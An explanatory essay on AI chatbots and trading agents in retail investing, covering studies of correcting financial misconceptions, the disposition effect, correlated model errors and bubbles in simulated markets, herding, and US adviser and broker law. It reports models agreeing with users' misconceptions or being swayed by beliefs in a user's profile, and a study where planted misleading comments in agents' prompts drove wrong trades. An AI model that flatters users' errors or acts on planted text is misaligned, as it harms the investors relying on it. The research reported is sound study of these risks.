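Ross and colleagues excluded 24 per cent of the first group but no more than 5 per cent of any other, partly because only the first group had to send at least three relevant messages. This could exaggerate the effect by removing uninterested people. If everyone they excluded had reacted like the people doing the unrelated task, the effect would still have been about 37 points, so the finding looks solid.

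Discussing a misconception without correcting it made some people more certain of it. After the undirected chat, 27.6 per cent of participants had moved at least five points further towards the misconception, compared with 10.8 per cent after the unrelated task. But the average belief hardly changed, so the chat seems to have pushed people in both directions. This is less alarming than a general strengthening of bad beliefs, but still bad for those who became surer of a mistake.

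Part of the reason may be that GPT-4o does not consistently reject the misconceptions itself. When Ross and colleagues asked it five times whether it agreed with each one, some answers agreed and others disagreed, and for several misconceptions the average answer was agreement. A client could therefore get a correction one day and encouragement the next, even if the model is not flattering the client.

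The third experiment tested how technical the explanation should be. Explanations pitched below a participant's level of financial knowledge changed beliefs by about 29 points less than explanations matched to it. Those pitched above it worked about as well as matched ones. A chatbot that oversimplifies may fail to persuade the confident investors who most need correcting.

All these results are self-reported beliefs, and a 49-point change on a questionnaire may lead to a much smaller change in how people invest. GPT-4o is also now an old model.

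### "Until it gets back to what I paid"

Suppose a client bought 100 shares at $40 and the price is now $28. The client asks a chatbot whether to hold the shares "until it gets back to what I paid".

An agreeable reply might say, perhaps correctly, that the company is profitable and that patient investors often do well, then suggest an order to sell at $40. That order uses the client's purchase price as a target, though there is no reason for the market price to return to it. The shares would have to rise by 43 per cent, which would take just over five years at 7 per cent a year. The reply also gives the client no plan if the price falls to $20.

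A better reply would ask whether the client would buy these shares today with $2,800 in cash. Apart from tax and trading costs, keeping them is the same choice. If the answer is no, the client should probably sell and buy something they want to own. A broad fund that earned 7 per cent a year would turn $2,800 into $4,000 in just over five years, so the client could make back the money without waiting for this share to recover.

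If the answer is yes, the client has a reason to hold that doesn't depend on the $40. The chatbot should then ask how much of the client's savings is in the share and what news would change their mind. If the client writes down the second answer, they can check it later, when they will be tempted to change their conditions for selling.

The purchase price does matter for tax. Selling in a taxable account would give the client a $1,200 loss to set against any gains, which is a reason to sell now rather than wait for $40.

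A chatbot could also overcorrect by telling every client to sell every losing share. The losing shares that Odean's investors kept lagged the market by only about one percentage point over the following year. A past fall is weak evidence that a share will fall again, so a client with a good reason to own it should keep it.

The client's wording makes the agreeable reply more likely, because the client assumes that $40 matters and asks only about patience. In Zhao and colleagues' test, beliefs in a user's profile misled GPT-5.2 far more than open disagreement did, and a client who mentions the purchase price gives the model something similar. Nobody appears to have published a test of this exact question on current models. Aamodt and colleagues have registered a trial that would come close, in which some investors can consult ChatGPT while trading.

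Clients can reduce the problem by leaving out the purchase price. They could tell the chatbot that they have $2,800 in one company, what share of their savings that is and when they will need the money, then ask whether the holding makes sense. They can ask about tax separately.

### From the answer to the account

People follow a chatbot's advice only partly. In spring 2024, Choi and colleagues tested this with 400 South Korean employees, who chose investments for a hypothetical pension and received a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant first chose a portfolio from eleven products, then saw either an aggressive recommendation from GPT-4 Turbo or a more conservative one from GPT-4o, and could change their choices.

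The difference between the final portfolios was about 37 per cent of the difference between the two recommendations. Four in five participants changed their portfolios, nearly all of them towards the advice and typically by about half the suggested amount. A short explanation of the recommendation had no detectable effect. The advice changed how much risk people took but did not measurably improve their return for that risk.

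Partial take-up limits both the damage from bad advice and the benefit of good advice. It also doesn't reliably filter out mistakes. Participants who wrongly thought their original portfolio was better than the recommended one changed their holdings as much as others did, but fewer of their changes followed the advice.

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) came closest to a field trial in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*. They gave customers of a large European savings bank investment advice produced either by AI alone or by AI and a human banker together. Giving the banker the final say did not make the advice worse. But the bank used a specialised system, not a general chatbot. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to use a general chatbot and followed their real portfolios. Choukhmane told MIT Sloan that very little is known about whether people act on AI advice.

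Simulations are a weak substitute for studies of real clients. For *ShiJianBench*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built artificial investors from language models and adjusted them until their overall trading resembled that of 7,199 real users. The artificial investors consulted different chatbots while the simulation replayed Chinese fund prices from 2021 to 2026. More accurate and personal replies did not always lead to correspondingly better investment results. This finding is plausible, but artificial investors that buy and sell as often as real people may not respond to advice as real people would.

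### Is it riskier to take advice or to delegate?

Within a single account, an agent that trades for a client is more likely to repeat a mistake than a chatbot that only gives advice. If a client tells an agent never to sell below the purchase price, the agent can apply that rule at every daily review. A client who gets the same bad idea from a chatbot still has to act on it each time, and may forget, lose interest or read better advice.

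Across all investors, bad advice from chatbots is probably a larger problem for now than bad trades by AI agents. In the eToro survey, nearly one in five retail investors used AI tools to choose or adjust investments, while Robinhood's agent accounts hold only about $1,700 on average. Suppose a chatbot recommends moving an extra 20 per cent of a $50,000 portfolio into a few popular shares, and the client follows 37 per cent of the advice, as in the Korean experiment. The client would move $3,700, more than twice the average agent account's balance.

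Mistakes in advice are also harder to find than mistakes by trading agents. A broker can calculate turnover, PGR and PLR from an agent's records and change the settings for thousands of accounts at once. The company behind a chatbot usually can't see whether a client sold the share, held it or ignored the answer. Delegating trades to agents would become the larger problem if customers moved their main savings into agent accounts and let the agents trade without approval.

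## What happens to prices when many agents share a bias?

When one investor pays too much for a share, another may be selling it too cheaply, and the two mistakes partly cancel out in the price. Copies of one language model that read the same data may all make the same mistake at once.

Suppose each of 100 traders misjudges a share's value by about $10. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates will be off by only about $1. If the correlation between any two traders' errors is 0.5, the average will be off by about $7, and adding more traders will barely improve it. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. For N traders whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ². Adding traders shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't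 change the second.

To estimate that correlation, Ross and colleagues asked seven models how they would trade in 64 invented situations. They removed the part of each answer explained by the gap between price and value, then compared the remainders. Averaging any number of these models would cut the variance of the remainder only by about half, as much as averaging two independent traders would. More capable models were more alike, and having the same developer made no significant difference to how similar models were.

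The measured remainder includes sensible reactions to price trends and analysts' views, so some of it isn't error. Weaker models may also answer more erratically, which would lower their correlation even if they had the same leanings. But *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) also reports that ten agents betting on questions with known answers tended to be wrong together on the hard ones.

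### A share of known value

Human errors don't always cancel out either. In the classic demonstration (Smith, Suchanek and Williams, 1988), people traded a share whose value they could calculate, because they knew how many dividends it would pay and the odds for each. Its value fell with each dividend. If the average dividend is 0.70, for example, the share is worth 7 with ten payments left and 6.30 with nine.

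Prices nevertheless rose far above the value and then crashed. When bids outnumbered offers in one period, the price tended to rise in the next. Paying 10 for a share worth 7 can make sense to someone who expects to sell it for 12, so a bubble can form even when everyone knows the value.

Two teams have since run a version of this market with language models. In this version, interest on cash and a guaranteed buyback keep the share's value at 14. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran each market for 30 rounds with 20 copies of one model, and ran 19 markets with people for comparison. Ouyang and Sui ran 20 rounds, in the same auction that produced their disposition result.

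Both teams reported the average squared gap between the price and the value, 14. The table gives the square root of that average, which is roughly how far the price typically was from the value.

| Traders | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | – |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 10.3 |
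| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | – | 0.03 |

Henning and colleagues concluded that language models price shares much more rationally than people do. Their agents finished with more similar portfolios than the human traders, which suggests less variety in strategy. Ouyang and Sui emphasised bubbles, but their results vary enormously between models. The average squared error was 113.8 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.05 for Llama 3.3 70B, a later model of the same size from the same company.

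The two teams' results are more compatible than their conclusions. Both found that some models kept prices close to the asset's value of 14 and others produced bubbles, and even the worst model stayed closer to that value than people did. The comparison is a little unfair to people, because the human markets ran for ten more rounds than Ouyang and Sui's. Cash earned 5 per cent a round, so 100 units grew to 265 over 20 rounds but 432 over 30, which left more money to push prices up.

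The choice of models can't explain the whole difference in results, since both studies tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both models did much worse in Ouyang and Sui's. One possible reason is that Henning and colleagues showed agents the buyback price in every round, while Ouyang and Sui gave the value only in the opening instructions. Henning and colleagues also kept orders within 20 per cent of the last price. Nobody seems to have tested which difference matters.

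Accurate pricing in this design may not carry over to others. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both post offers, markets of language models reached the competitive price less reliably than human markets.

### How a price rise feeds itself

Ouyang and Sui's agents extrapolated from recent price changes. After a 10 per cent price rise in the latest round, they forecast a return 4 to 6 percentage points higher over the next ten rounds than they otherwise would have. Ouyang and Sui interpret this as agents turning short-term trends into long-term ones. But most of the extra return came in about the first two rounds of the forecast, so the agents seem to have expected the momentum to fade but not reverse.

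The agents then traded on these forecasts. An agent that expected a return 10 percentage points higher in the coming round was 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer. Ouyang and Sui say this link is much stronger than it is in people, who often fail to act on their expectations. But the human study they cite measured portfolio shares rather than buy orders, so the effect sizes aren't directly comparable.

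Together, these habits can create a loop in which rising prices lead to higher forecasts and more bids, which push prices up again. As in the human markets, an excess of bids predicted a higher price in the next round. During bubbles, the agents' notes also contained more plans to follow the trend or sell overpriced shares to later buyers.

An agent can be right to forecast that a bubble will continue. In the market used in *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026), six agents forecast the price of a share worth 60, and their average forecast largely determines the price. If all six forecast 60, the price is 60, but if they all forecast 100, it is about 98. An agent that forecasts 60 while the others forecast 100 will be badly wrong.

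When all six agents used the same model, four of the 15 models always produced a bubble, defined as a price above 300 for at least three periods. One did so in 40 per cent of runs and ten never did. Gemini 3 Flash forecast exactly 60 every time. People had produced bubbles in five of six markets.

Saxena and colleagues then put six different models in one market. Only two of the models had formed bubbles in markets with only copies of themselves, yet about half of the 50 runs of the mixed market produced a bubble. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini both stopped forecasting a price of 60 when their five rivals were trend-followers. Gemini earned more than those rivals and made the price swings larger, while GPT-5 Mini earned less and made them smaller. Henning and colleagues also saw a bubble in one of their three mixed markets.

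These results complicate the case against using many copies of one model. Six copies of a model that correctly identifies the asset's value keep the price steady, and replacing some of them with different models can make the market less stable. Stability depends on whether the agents' shared belief is right and whether enough agents still trade on the asset's value after prices move.

### Prompts that inflate or shrink a bubble

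Ouyang and Sui also gave every agent in a market an extra instruction that encouraged or discouraged a particular habit. They don't state the unit of their results, but the figures appear to be average prices, which can be compared with a value of 14.

| Instruction to all agents | Average price |
|---|---|
| No extra instruction | 16.96 |
| Believe that a new era has begun | 22.53 |
| Chase momentum | 22.28 |
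| Ride the bubble and resell | 22.02 |
| Show more of the disposition effect | 15.22 |
| Rely less on past price trends | 14.73 |
| Be more averse to losses | 14.09 |

If those figures are prices, the "new era" instruction raised the overpricing from about 3 units to 8.5, and discouraging extrapolation cut it to 0.7. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require such "cognitive guardrails" in the prompts of commercial trading agents. However, the prompts that discouraged a habit also directed agents back to the share's constant value, which no regulator can supply for a real company.

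The lowest price came from making the agents more loss-averse, presumably because this bias made them reluctant to pay much more than 14 for something they could sell back for only 14. Encouraging the disposition effect also seems to have lowered the price, though that result could be due to chance (t = −1.83). A lower price would make sense, because agents eager to sell winners supply more shares as the price rises. A bias that costs each investor money can therefore steady the market when everyone has it, whereas shared extrapolation destabilizes it.

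### When every agent reads the same wrong story

Agents can also make the same mistakes because they share a source. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which a share's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Language models traded alongside "noise traders", which bought and sold at random. The price followed the value more closely as models replaced more of the noise traders.

The researchers then added eight comments to every agent's prompt in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When the value rose to 120 and the price was still near 100, an agent that believed the comments would put the value at around 90 and sell, although it should have bought. When all the traders were language models, the price was five to seven times as far from the value as in a market of random traders. Only 42 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders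 pushed the price towards the value, compared with 100 per cent when the comments were neutral and mixed.

This is a severe test because the comments were unanimous, never stopped, and told agents to trade on the lower estimate. People who received the same messages might also have sold, but Ross and colleagues didn't run a human comparison. Agents in real markets will usually find some disagreement in the news, unless it all comes from one supplier.

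### Following the crowd

Agents that share a bias can trade in the same direction without paying attention to each other. *Herding*, by contrast, means ignoring one's own information to copy other traders. Hansen and Lee (2025) tested four older models for herding in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals.

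The share price starts at 50. If an event occurs, the share's value becomes 0 or 100 with equal probability, and each trader receives a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. Traders also see earlier trades. Before learning their signal, they decide whether they would buy, sell or do nothing if it is good news, and what they would do if it is bad news.

In one version, the event is certain, the price fully reflects past trades, and following the signal is always best. In another, the event has only a 15 per cent chance of occurring. If it occurs, informed traders know but the market maker who sets the price doesn't, so the price lags and copying earlier buyers can be profitable. The table uses the results in Hansen and Lee's June 2026 slides.

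| Traders | Followed own signal | Followed the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, event certain | 45.7% | 4.9% |
| Models, event certain | 61.0% | 0% |
| Professionals, event uncertain | 50.9% | 6.2% |
| Models, event uncertain | 97.4% | 0% |
| Models told how to maximise profit, event uncertain | 18.7% | 47.4% |

The models never herded without the extra guidance, but the professionals rarely did either, so there was little herding to remove. The models' independence was also partly a mistake. In one case, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the share at 70 after good news and 30 after bad news, as if the earlier trades contained no information. Taking those trades into account gives values of 96 and 83, so buying was the best choice in both cases.

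After Hansen and Lee explained to the models how to make optimal decisions, the models followed the crowd almost half the time, and their average expected profit roughly quadrupled. A firm that wants its agent to make money has a strong incentive to give it similar guidance. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that no experiment has tested whether agents herd more when markets are under stress.

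*Ex Machina*, a paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues published by the European Central Bank, studies something closer to a bank run. AI investors decided whether to withdraw from a fund, where each withdrawal made staying less attractive for the others. When the fund was clearly weak or clearly strong, the language models made the same choice as each other. In between, identically prompted models formed different beliefs about what the others would do, and only some withdrew. Copies of one model therefore don't always act alike, particularly when they have to guess each other's behaviour.

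Hansen and Lee do not study the effects of many traders using the same model. Each of their agents had a private signal to follow, but thousands of brokerage agents may have only the same prices and headlines.

### One token, 1,544 buyers

The clearest case of real accounts making the same trade at once comes from the token fleet, in which every agent ran on the same Qwen model. Barton and colleagues report that 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought a token called FEET within one hour on 1 March 2026. Purchases peaked at 441 in a minute, while the whole fleet averaged only about 600 trades an hour across all its tokens.

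The shared model may not have been the cause. The agents also shared a prompt design and a list of 12 tokens, and many customers could have reacted to the same excitement by changing their instructions. Separating these explanations would require running different models on the same accounts' data for that hour.

The losses that followed are also uncertain. Barton and colleagues report on 908 accounts that bought on launch day, so they leave out at least part of the crowd of 1,544. Only 82 of these accounts still held the token when the researchers checked. Of these holders, 89 per cent were losing money, and the average loss was 20.1 per cent. The other 826 accounts had sold, perhaps at a profit, but the paper doesn't give their results.

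Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. The fleet made about 100 trades every ten minutes, so this threshold was easy to meet. The accounts' holdings also grew more alike. Of the tokens held by either account in a pair, the average share held by both rose from 30 to 47 per cent. But the competition periodically eliminated the weakest token, and with fewer tokens to choose from, holdings would overlap more even if the agents chose at random.

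### Could this move a large stock market?

Trading agents that share a bias probably don't move prices yet. If customers put all of the roughly $250 million in Robinhood's agentic accounts into one company worth $1 trillion, they would own 0.025 per cent of it. Small companies and crypto tokens are much more exposed, since the same sum is more than twice the value of a $100 million company.

The simulated markets also lack some of the forces that correct prices. Ouyang and Sui's agents couldn't borrow shares to bet on a fall, and there were no professional investors to profit from the agents' mistakes. But every agent knew exactly what the share was worth, which no one knows about a real company. The first two differences tend to make simulated bubbles larger than real ones and the third tends to make them smaller, so the size of a simulated bubble can't be used as a forecast for the stock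 market.

Chatbot advice could become a larger source of shared error than agents' trades, but people act on it at different times, which spreads out the effect on prices.

For now, the agents' customers are likely to bear most of the cost. If 1,000 agents review the same thinly traded share at 9.30 each morning and each orders $1,700 of it, $1.7 million in orders arrives at once, and the later orders fill at higher prices. A broker could reduce that cost by spreading the reviews across the day, although the agents would still be buying the same share.

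## Who owes the customer a duty when an agent trades or advises?

A customer could complain of excessive trading if a human broker persuaded them to buy and sell shares every day of the year. When a language model makes the same trades, United States law may hold the firm behind it responsible or treat every trade as the customer's own decision, depending mostly on whether anyone gave the customer advice and what kind of business gave it.

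### Investment advisers

Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an investment adviser is a person or company in the business of advising others, for compensation, about securities such as shares, bonds and funds. Unless an exemption applies, an adviser must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US markets regulator, or with a state. The definition doesn't depend on whether a human composes the advice. According to *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), a guide by the law firm Debevoise, an AI tool that generates investment advice could trigger the registration requirement.

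An adviser owes its clients a *fiduciary duty*, which the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides into care and loyalty. Care means giving advice that serves the client's objectives, seeking the best available terms for trades, and monitoring the client's investments throughout the relationship. Loyalty means the adviser can't put its own interests ahead of the client's. It must either eliminate a conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

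These duties already apply to advisers that use software. Debevoise gives the example of BlueCrest Capital, which the SEC charged with failing to disclose that an algorithm managed a significant portion of client assets and performed worse than the firm's human traders.

The SEC can prove some breaches of the Advisers Act by showing negligence, so an adviser's good intentions are no defense to those claims. This matters for language models because a model may give advice that nobody intended.

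The Act excludes brokers whose advice is "solely incidental" to their brokerage business and who receive no special compensation for it. Morgan Lewis' *Deciphering the SEC's Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* explains how the SEC clarified this exclusion in 2019. A broker with unlimited authority to choose a customer's trades falls outside the exclusion and must follow the rules for advisers.

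The Act also excludes publishers. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court let Christopher Lowe keep publishing his newsletters even though his firm had lost its registration as an adviser after his criminal convictions. The newsletters qualified as genuine publications of general and regular circulation because they offered every subscriber the same commentary and did not advise anyone on a particular portfolio.

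### When a broker makes a recommendation

Regulation Best Interest, which took effect in June 2020, covers brokers that advise retail customers. It requires a broker to act in the customer's best interest "when making a recommendation" of a trade, an investment strategy or a type of account (eCFR, *Regulation best interest*). The broker must also disclose its fees and conflicts of interest, and have written policies for handling the conflicts.

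The broker must also take reasonable care, which has three parts:

- It must understand the risks, rewards and costs of what it recommends.
- It must have a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation suits this customer's finances, goals and tolerance for risk.
- If it recommends a series of trades, it must reasonably believe that the series as a whole is not excessive, even if each trade would be acceptable on its own.

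A broker's duty applies when it makes a recommendation, unlike an adviser's. A broker that recommends a fund in March doesn't normally have to check in September whether the fund still suits the customer.

Much therefore depends on what counts as a recommendation. In *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest* (2020), SEC staff consider whether a message could reasonably be viewed as a "call to action". The more closely the message is tailored to the customer, the more likely they are to treat it as a recommendation. A broker does not make a recommendation merely by handing out a business card at a dinner party and offering to talk about the firm's services. Telling a customer the annual limit on contributions to a retirement account is generally not a recommendation either. These staff answers have no legal force of their own.

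Customers can't waive the rule's protections. A disclaimer could help show that a message was general information, but it can't cancel the duty once the broker has made a recommendation.

The rule covers only securities. Much of the real-money evidence about agents, including Alpha Arena's first season and the token fleet, comes from trades in cryptocurrencies and cryptocurrency futures, which mostly fall outside the rule.

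### A broker's built-in agent

An agent that follows the instruction "Buy $200 of Ford stock" gives no advice. The difficult cases arise when the agent chooses the stock, suggests selling a holding, or trades without asking.

Robinhood maintains that hosting agents is not the same as providing financial advice. Roberts reports that the company compares an agent's suggestions and actions to a customer asking the internet or a friend. In its February 2026 terms for Cortex Assistant, an earlier AI tool in its app, Robinhood (2026) similarly described the tool's answers as information rather than recommendations. But Cortex could only prepare orders, and the customer had to confirm each one.

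The new agents can do more. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which covers employees who tested a pre-release version, describes the agent as "a first-party experience" powered by another company's model. The agent could trade without confirmation when approvals were off, and run automated tasks as often as every minute. The agreement still made the tester responsible for the strategy and the resulting trades, though the terms for customers may differ.

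Robinhood has a reasonable case for much of what an agent does. The customer chooses the model, writes the instructions and can insist on approving every trade. Robinhood (2023) pointed out in a letter to state regulators that brokers have relied for over twenty years on guidance that lets them offer research pages, news alerts and stock screeners without making recommendations. Asking an agent to list large utilities with dividends above 4 per cent is much the same as using a screener.

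A broader duty could also leave customers with fewer tools. In the same letter, Robinhood argued that brokers would restrict the information they offer under a proposed state rule that counted almost any promotion of a security as a recommendation. The company has an interest in saying so, but its own practice gives the argument some support. It doesn't offer its portfolio recommendations in Massachusetts, which imposes a fiduciary duty on brokers that give advice, though it doesn't say that this is the reason. If brokers withdrew their built-in agents, some customers would connect outside agents instead.

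The comparison with a friend weakens when the agent proposes a specific trade to a specific customer. A friend doesn't normally read the customer's account, place the order, or work for a company that makes money when the customer trades. The agent that Robinhood's employees tested also kept a memory of the user's holdings and past conversations to personalise its behaviour. SEC staff treat tailoring as a sign of a recommendation, and a proposed order awaiting the customer's approval looks very much like a call to action.

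Robinhood also accepts that software can make recommendations. In its 2023 letter, it described an algorithm that collects information about a customer and selects a portfolio, and agreed that the result "falls squarely within" the definition. Its *Regulation Best Interest Disclosure*, dated August 2025, lists two kinds of recommendation: portfolios of exchange-traded funds, and enrolment in a programme that lends out customers' shares. The company's *Disclosure Library* still contained that version at the end of October 2026, a month after Robinhood announced its built-in agents.

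There seems to be little reason to treat a portfolio that Robinhood's formula picks for a customer as a recommendation, but not one that GPT-6 Sol picks for the same customer in the same app. Robinhood's best answer is that it designed the formula but doesn't write the model's replies. That argument is weaker because Robinhood does more than pass messages between the customer and the model. According to the test agreement, it also provides the tools, the account connection and the interface.

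Using another company's model doesn't usually excuse a broker either. Debevoise says a firm that recommends an investment has no "GenAI made me do it" defence. That advice is mainly for firms whose staff use AI to prepare recommendations, so it doesn't settle whether a hosted agent's suggestions count as the broker's own.

A broker may also become an adviser when a customer turns approvals off. Robinhood already owns a registered adviser that manages customers' portfolios. Under the *RAM Advisory Agreement*, the customer gives that adviser full authority to trade without notice or approval. A customer who tells a built-in agent to "grow my money" and turns off approvals has handed over similar power, though only over the money in the agent's account. If a court attributed the agent's choices to Robinhood, the exclusion for brokers might no longer apply.

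Narrow instructions would give a different result. An agent told to buy $100 of a fund whenever its price falls by 2 per cent exercises almost no discretion, even if it never asks for approval.

Robinhood's position is probably right for orders the customer specifies, but doubtful for trades the agent generates. One agent can handle both kinds within a minute, so courts may have to look at individual conversations and trades.

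### A customer's own agent

Robinhood has a stronger case for treating investment decisions as the customer's when the customer connects an outside agent. It classes the agent's account as self-directed and tells customers in its setup guide that "all investment decisions are yours". Robinhood's *RHF Use and Risk Disclosures* already treat orders as decisions by the customer or their authorised agent.

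Answers from the SEC's staff support this reading. In one example, Firm A recommends a trade and the customer makes it in a self-directed account at Firm B. Regulation Best Interest applies to Firm A but not to Firm B, unless Firm B also recommends the trade. Robinhood resembles Firm B. Firm A is a regulated broker, but an AI company in its position may not be, so it may be that neither the AI company nor Robinhood owes the customer a duty to give good advice.

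A broker could still take on a duty by encouraging the customer to open the account. According to the staff answers, recommending a self-directed account is covered even if the broker never recommends anything afterwards. A broker would therefore need a reasonable basis for telling a particular customer that an agent would suit their savings. A general advertisement probably would not count as a recommendation.

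Robinhood's guide seems to have been written with this line in mind. Its sample instructions for agents use invented ticker symbols, such as ROAR, with a note that the examples aren't recommendations. Robinhood also says in *Put institutional power to work*, the page advertising its built-in agents, that it doesn't "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" third-party agents. That disclaimer fits an agent the customer brings from outside much better than one Robinhood supplies.

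The AI company's position is less clear. Debevoise warns that a developer whose tool places trades for others could count as a broker, depending on how the tool works. One traditional sign of a broker is being paid for each trade, and a company that charges a monthly subscription for a general model isn't paid that way. Someone who sells a ready-made trading agent with its own strategy looks much more like an adviser. If the customer wrote the strategy and connected a general model to it, there may be no adviser.

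Lawyers at Husch Blackwell are also unsure who counts as the adviser. In LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), they write that it could be the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it or the firm that licenses it to users. They expect the SEC to decide case by case through enforcement, possibly after years of litigation.

Rules that depend on intent are particularly hard to apply to agents. *Spoofing*, for example, means placing an order with the intention of cancelling it before it fills, usually to mislead other traders. If an agent places and cancels orders this way, it is unclear whose intention a court should examine. Robinhood's test agreement made the user responsible for manipulative trading whether or not they intended it. A contract can divide responsibility between a broker and its customer, but it can't prevent a regulator from bringing a case against either.

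### A general chatbot asked what to buy

Regulation Best Interest applies to a chatbot's developer only if the developer is a broker. A developer that isn't a broker may still owe the customer a duty as an investment adviser.

A developer that charges for its chatbot receives compensation, but it could argue that it isn't in the business of giving investment advice, since people use the chatbot for everything from recipes to software. But in a 1987 release, SEC staff took the view that a person is in that business if they give specific investment advice in more than rare and isolated cases. Popular chatbots probably give such advice many times a day.

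The developer could also claim to be a publisher, as Lowe was. That claim is strongest for questions such as "What is an index fund?", where everyone gets much the same answer. It is harder to defend when a user gives their age, savings and debts and asks for a portfolio, because the answer goes to one person and is meant to fit their circumstances. In its 2019 interpretation, the SEC left open how far the Advisers Act applies to different types of impersonal advice.

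A developer can reduce the risk by training its model to give only general information, as OpenAI told Katanich it does with ChatGPT. But what the model tells people matters more than how its developer describes it. In Choukhmane and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 answered personal requests with advice detailed enough for the researchers to simulate a lifetime of investing. That seems much closer to personal advice than to Lowe's newsletters.

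A court might still hesitate to apply the Act. In *Lowe*, the majority interpreted the statute narrowly and so avoided deciding whether the First Amendment protected the newsletters. A chatbot developer would probably raise the same free-speech argument. For now, a client who follows a chatbot's bad advice can't count on having a claim against an adviser.

### How overtrading meets the law

Regulators commonly treat annual turnover above 6, or yearly costs above 20 per cent of the customer's equity in the account, as a sign of possible excessive trading, though neither figure is a fixed limit. FINRA's *Reg BI and Form CRS* lists high turnover and a high ratio of costs to equity as factors that can make a recommended series of trades excessive, given the customer's investment profile.

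The $10,000 account worked out earlier, in which an agent buys and sells $1,000 of shares each trading day, gives contradictory results.

| | Annual turnover | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guidepost | Above 6 | Above 20% |
| Agent trading $1,000 each way daily | 25 | 5% |
| Turnover of 6 at 1990s costs | 6 | 24% |
| Most active fifth of Barber and Odean's households | 2.6 | 6.5% |

The agent's turnover is more than four times the guidepost of 6, but its costs are only a quarter of the 20 per cent guidepost. The two measures agreed more closely in the 1990s, when a purchase and later sale cost about 4 per cent, so a turnover of 6 cost about 24 per cent a year. At 10 basis points for each purchase or sale, an agent would need a turnover of 100 to reach the 20 per cent guidepost, which would mean replacing about 40 per cent of the account every trading day.

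Even the 5 per cent may be too high for this purpose. The usual calculation counts charges such as commissions, but an account at a commission-free broker may lose money mainly through the bid-ask spread. The calculated ratio could then be close to zero while the customer loses hundreds of dollars a year.

The guideposts would also miss much ordinary overtrading, because regulators designed them to catch brokers who abuse customers' accounts. The most active fifth of households were well below both thresholds, even though trading hurt their returns badly.

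A commission-free broker may still gain from heavy trading. Robinhood states in its 2025 disclosure that it earns revenue from the firms it sends customers' orders to, and "therefore has a monetary incentive for you to trade more". A human broker who earned commissions had the same incentive, but the customer could see the charge.

High turnover doesn't break Regulation Best Interest unless the broker recommended the trades. If a customer's own agent produced a turnover of 25, the broker probably wouldn't have broken any rule on excessive trading. If the broker's built-in agent proposed the same trades, the broker's liability would depend on whether the proposals counted as the broker's recommendations.

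A customer could instead allege *churning*, a type of fraud in which a broker trades excessively to benefit itself. The customer would have to prove that the broker controlled the account and acted with intent or recklessness. A built-in agent with approvals turned off might meet the control test, but intent would be hard to prove if the model traded too much through poor judgement.

The law has no similar guideposts for the disposition effect or for chasing losses, but the duty of care could still cover both. An agent that raises its stakes after a loss may recommend more risk than the customer's profile allows. The rule can also cover a recommendation to hold, so if a built-in agent tells a customer to keep a share until it returns to its purchase price, the broker could need a better reason for that advice.

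Records from many accounts could help show whether the broker took reasonable care. If its agents sold winners far more readily than losers, regardless of customers' goals and taxes, the broker would struggle to argue that each sale suited the customer. In the version Robinhood's employees tested, the software sent the model the average cost of each holding, which could prompt a disposition effect. A broker with a duty of care would have good reason to test whether hiding that figure changed what the agent sold.

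### The dispute over new rules

An SEC proposal on predictive data analytics would have avoided much of the argument about recommendations. It would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in the technology they used with investors, whether or not they made a recommendation. The SEC published the proposal on 9 August 2023, according to Armstrong Teasdale's *How Should You Care* (2025). Critics objected that its definition of technology was broad enough to include spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

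The rule would have covered only some of the biases in trading and advisory agents. A broker that earns money from trades has a conflict of interest if it offers an agent that encourages trading. But if an agent sells winners too early because it learned the habit from its training text, that may benefit nobody, so a rule about conflicts might not cover it.

In a May 2026 speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins called it "erroneous" to treat AI as requiring an entirely new regulatory regime. He compared AI with earlier tools such as the telegraph and the ticker tape. He said firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy and for telling investors how they use them. He also acknowledged that errors could spread quickly if many firms adopted the same tools.

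Atkins has a good point that detailed rules could be out of date within months. Duties of care and loyalty don't depend on the technology, and a regulator can apply them to a model that didn't exist when Congress wrote the law. But these duties bind only people who fit the legal categories. A firm can design its service, or word its terms, to stay outside the definitions of "adviser" and "recommendation". If it does, there may be nobody who owes the customer these duties.

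Other SEC officials have left the question open. In February 2026, Brian Daly, who heads the division that oversees advisers and funds, invited firms to propose uses of AI but announced no new rules. He imagined a fund offering an AI agent to answer investors' questions, asked whether it would have to register as an investment adviser, and called such problems "solvable" (Tunstall, 2026, *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation And Industry Dialogue*).

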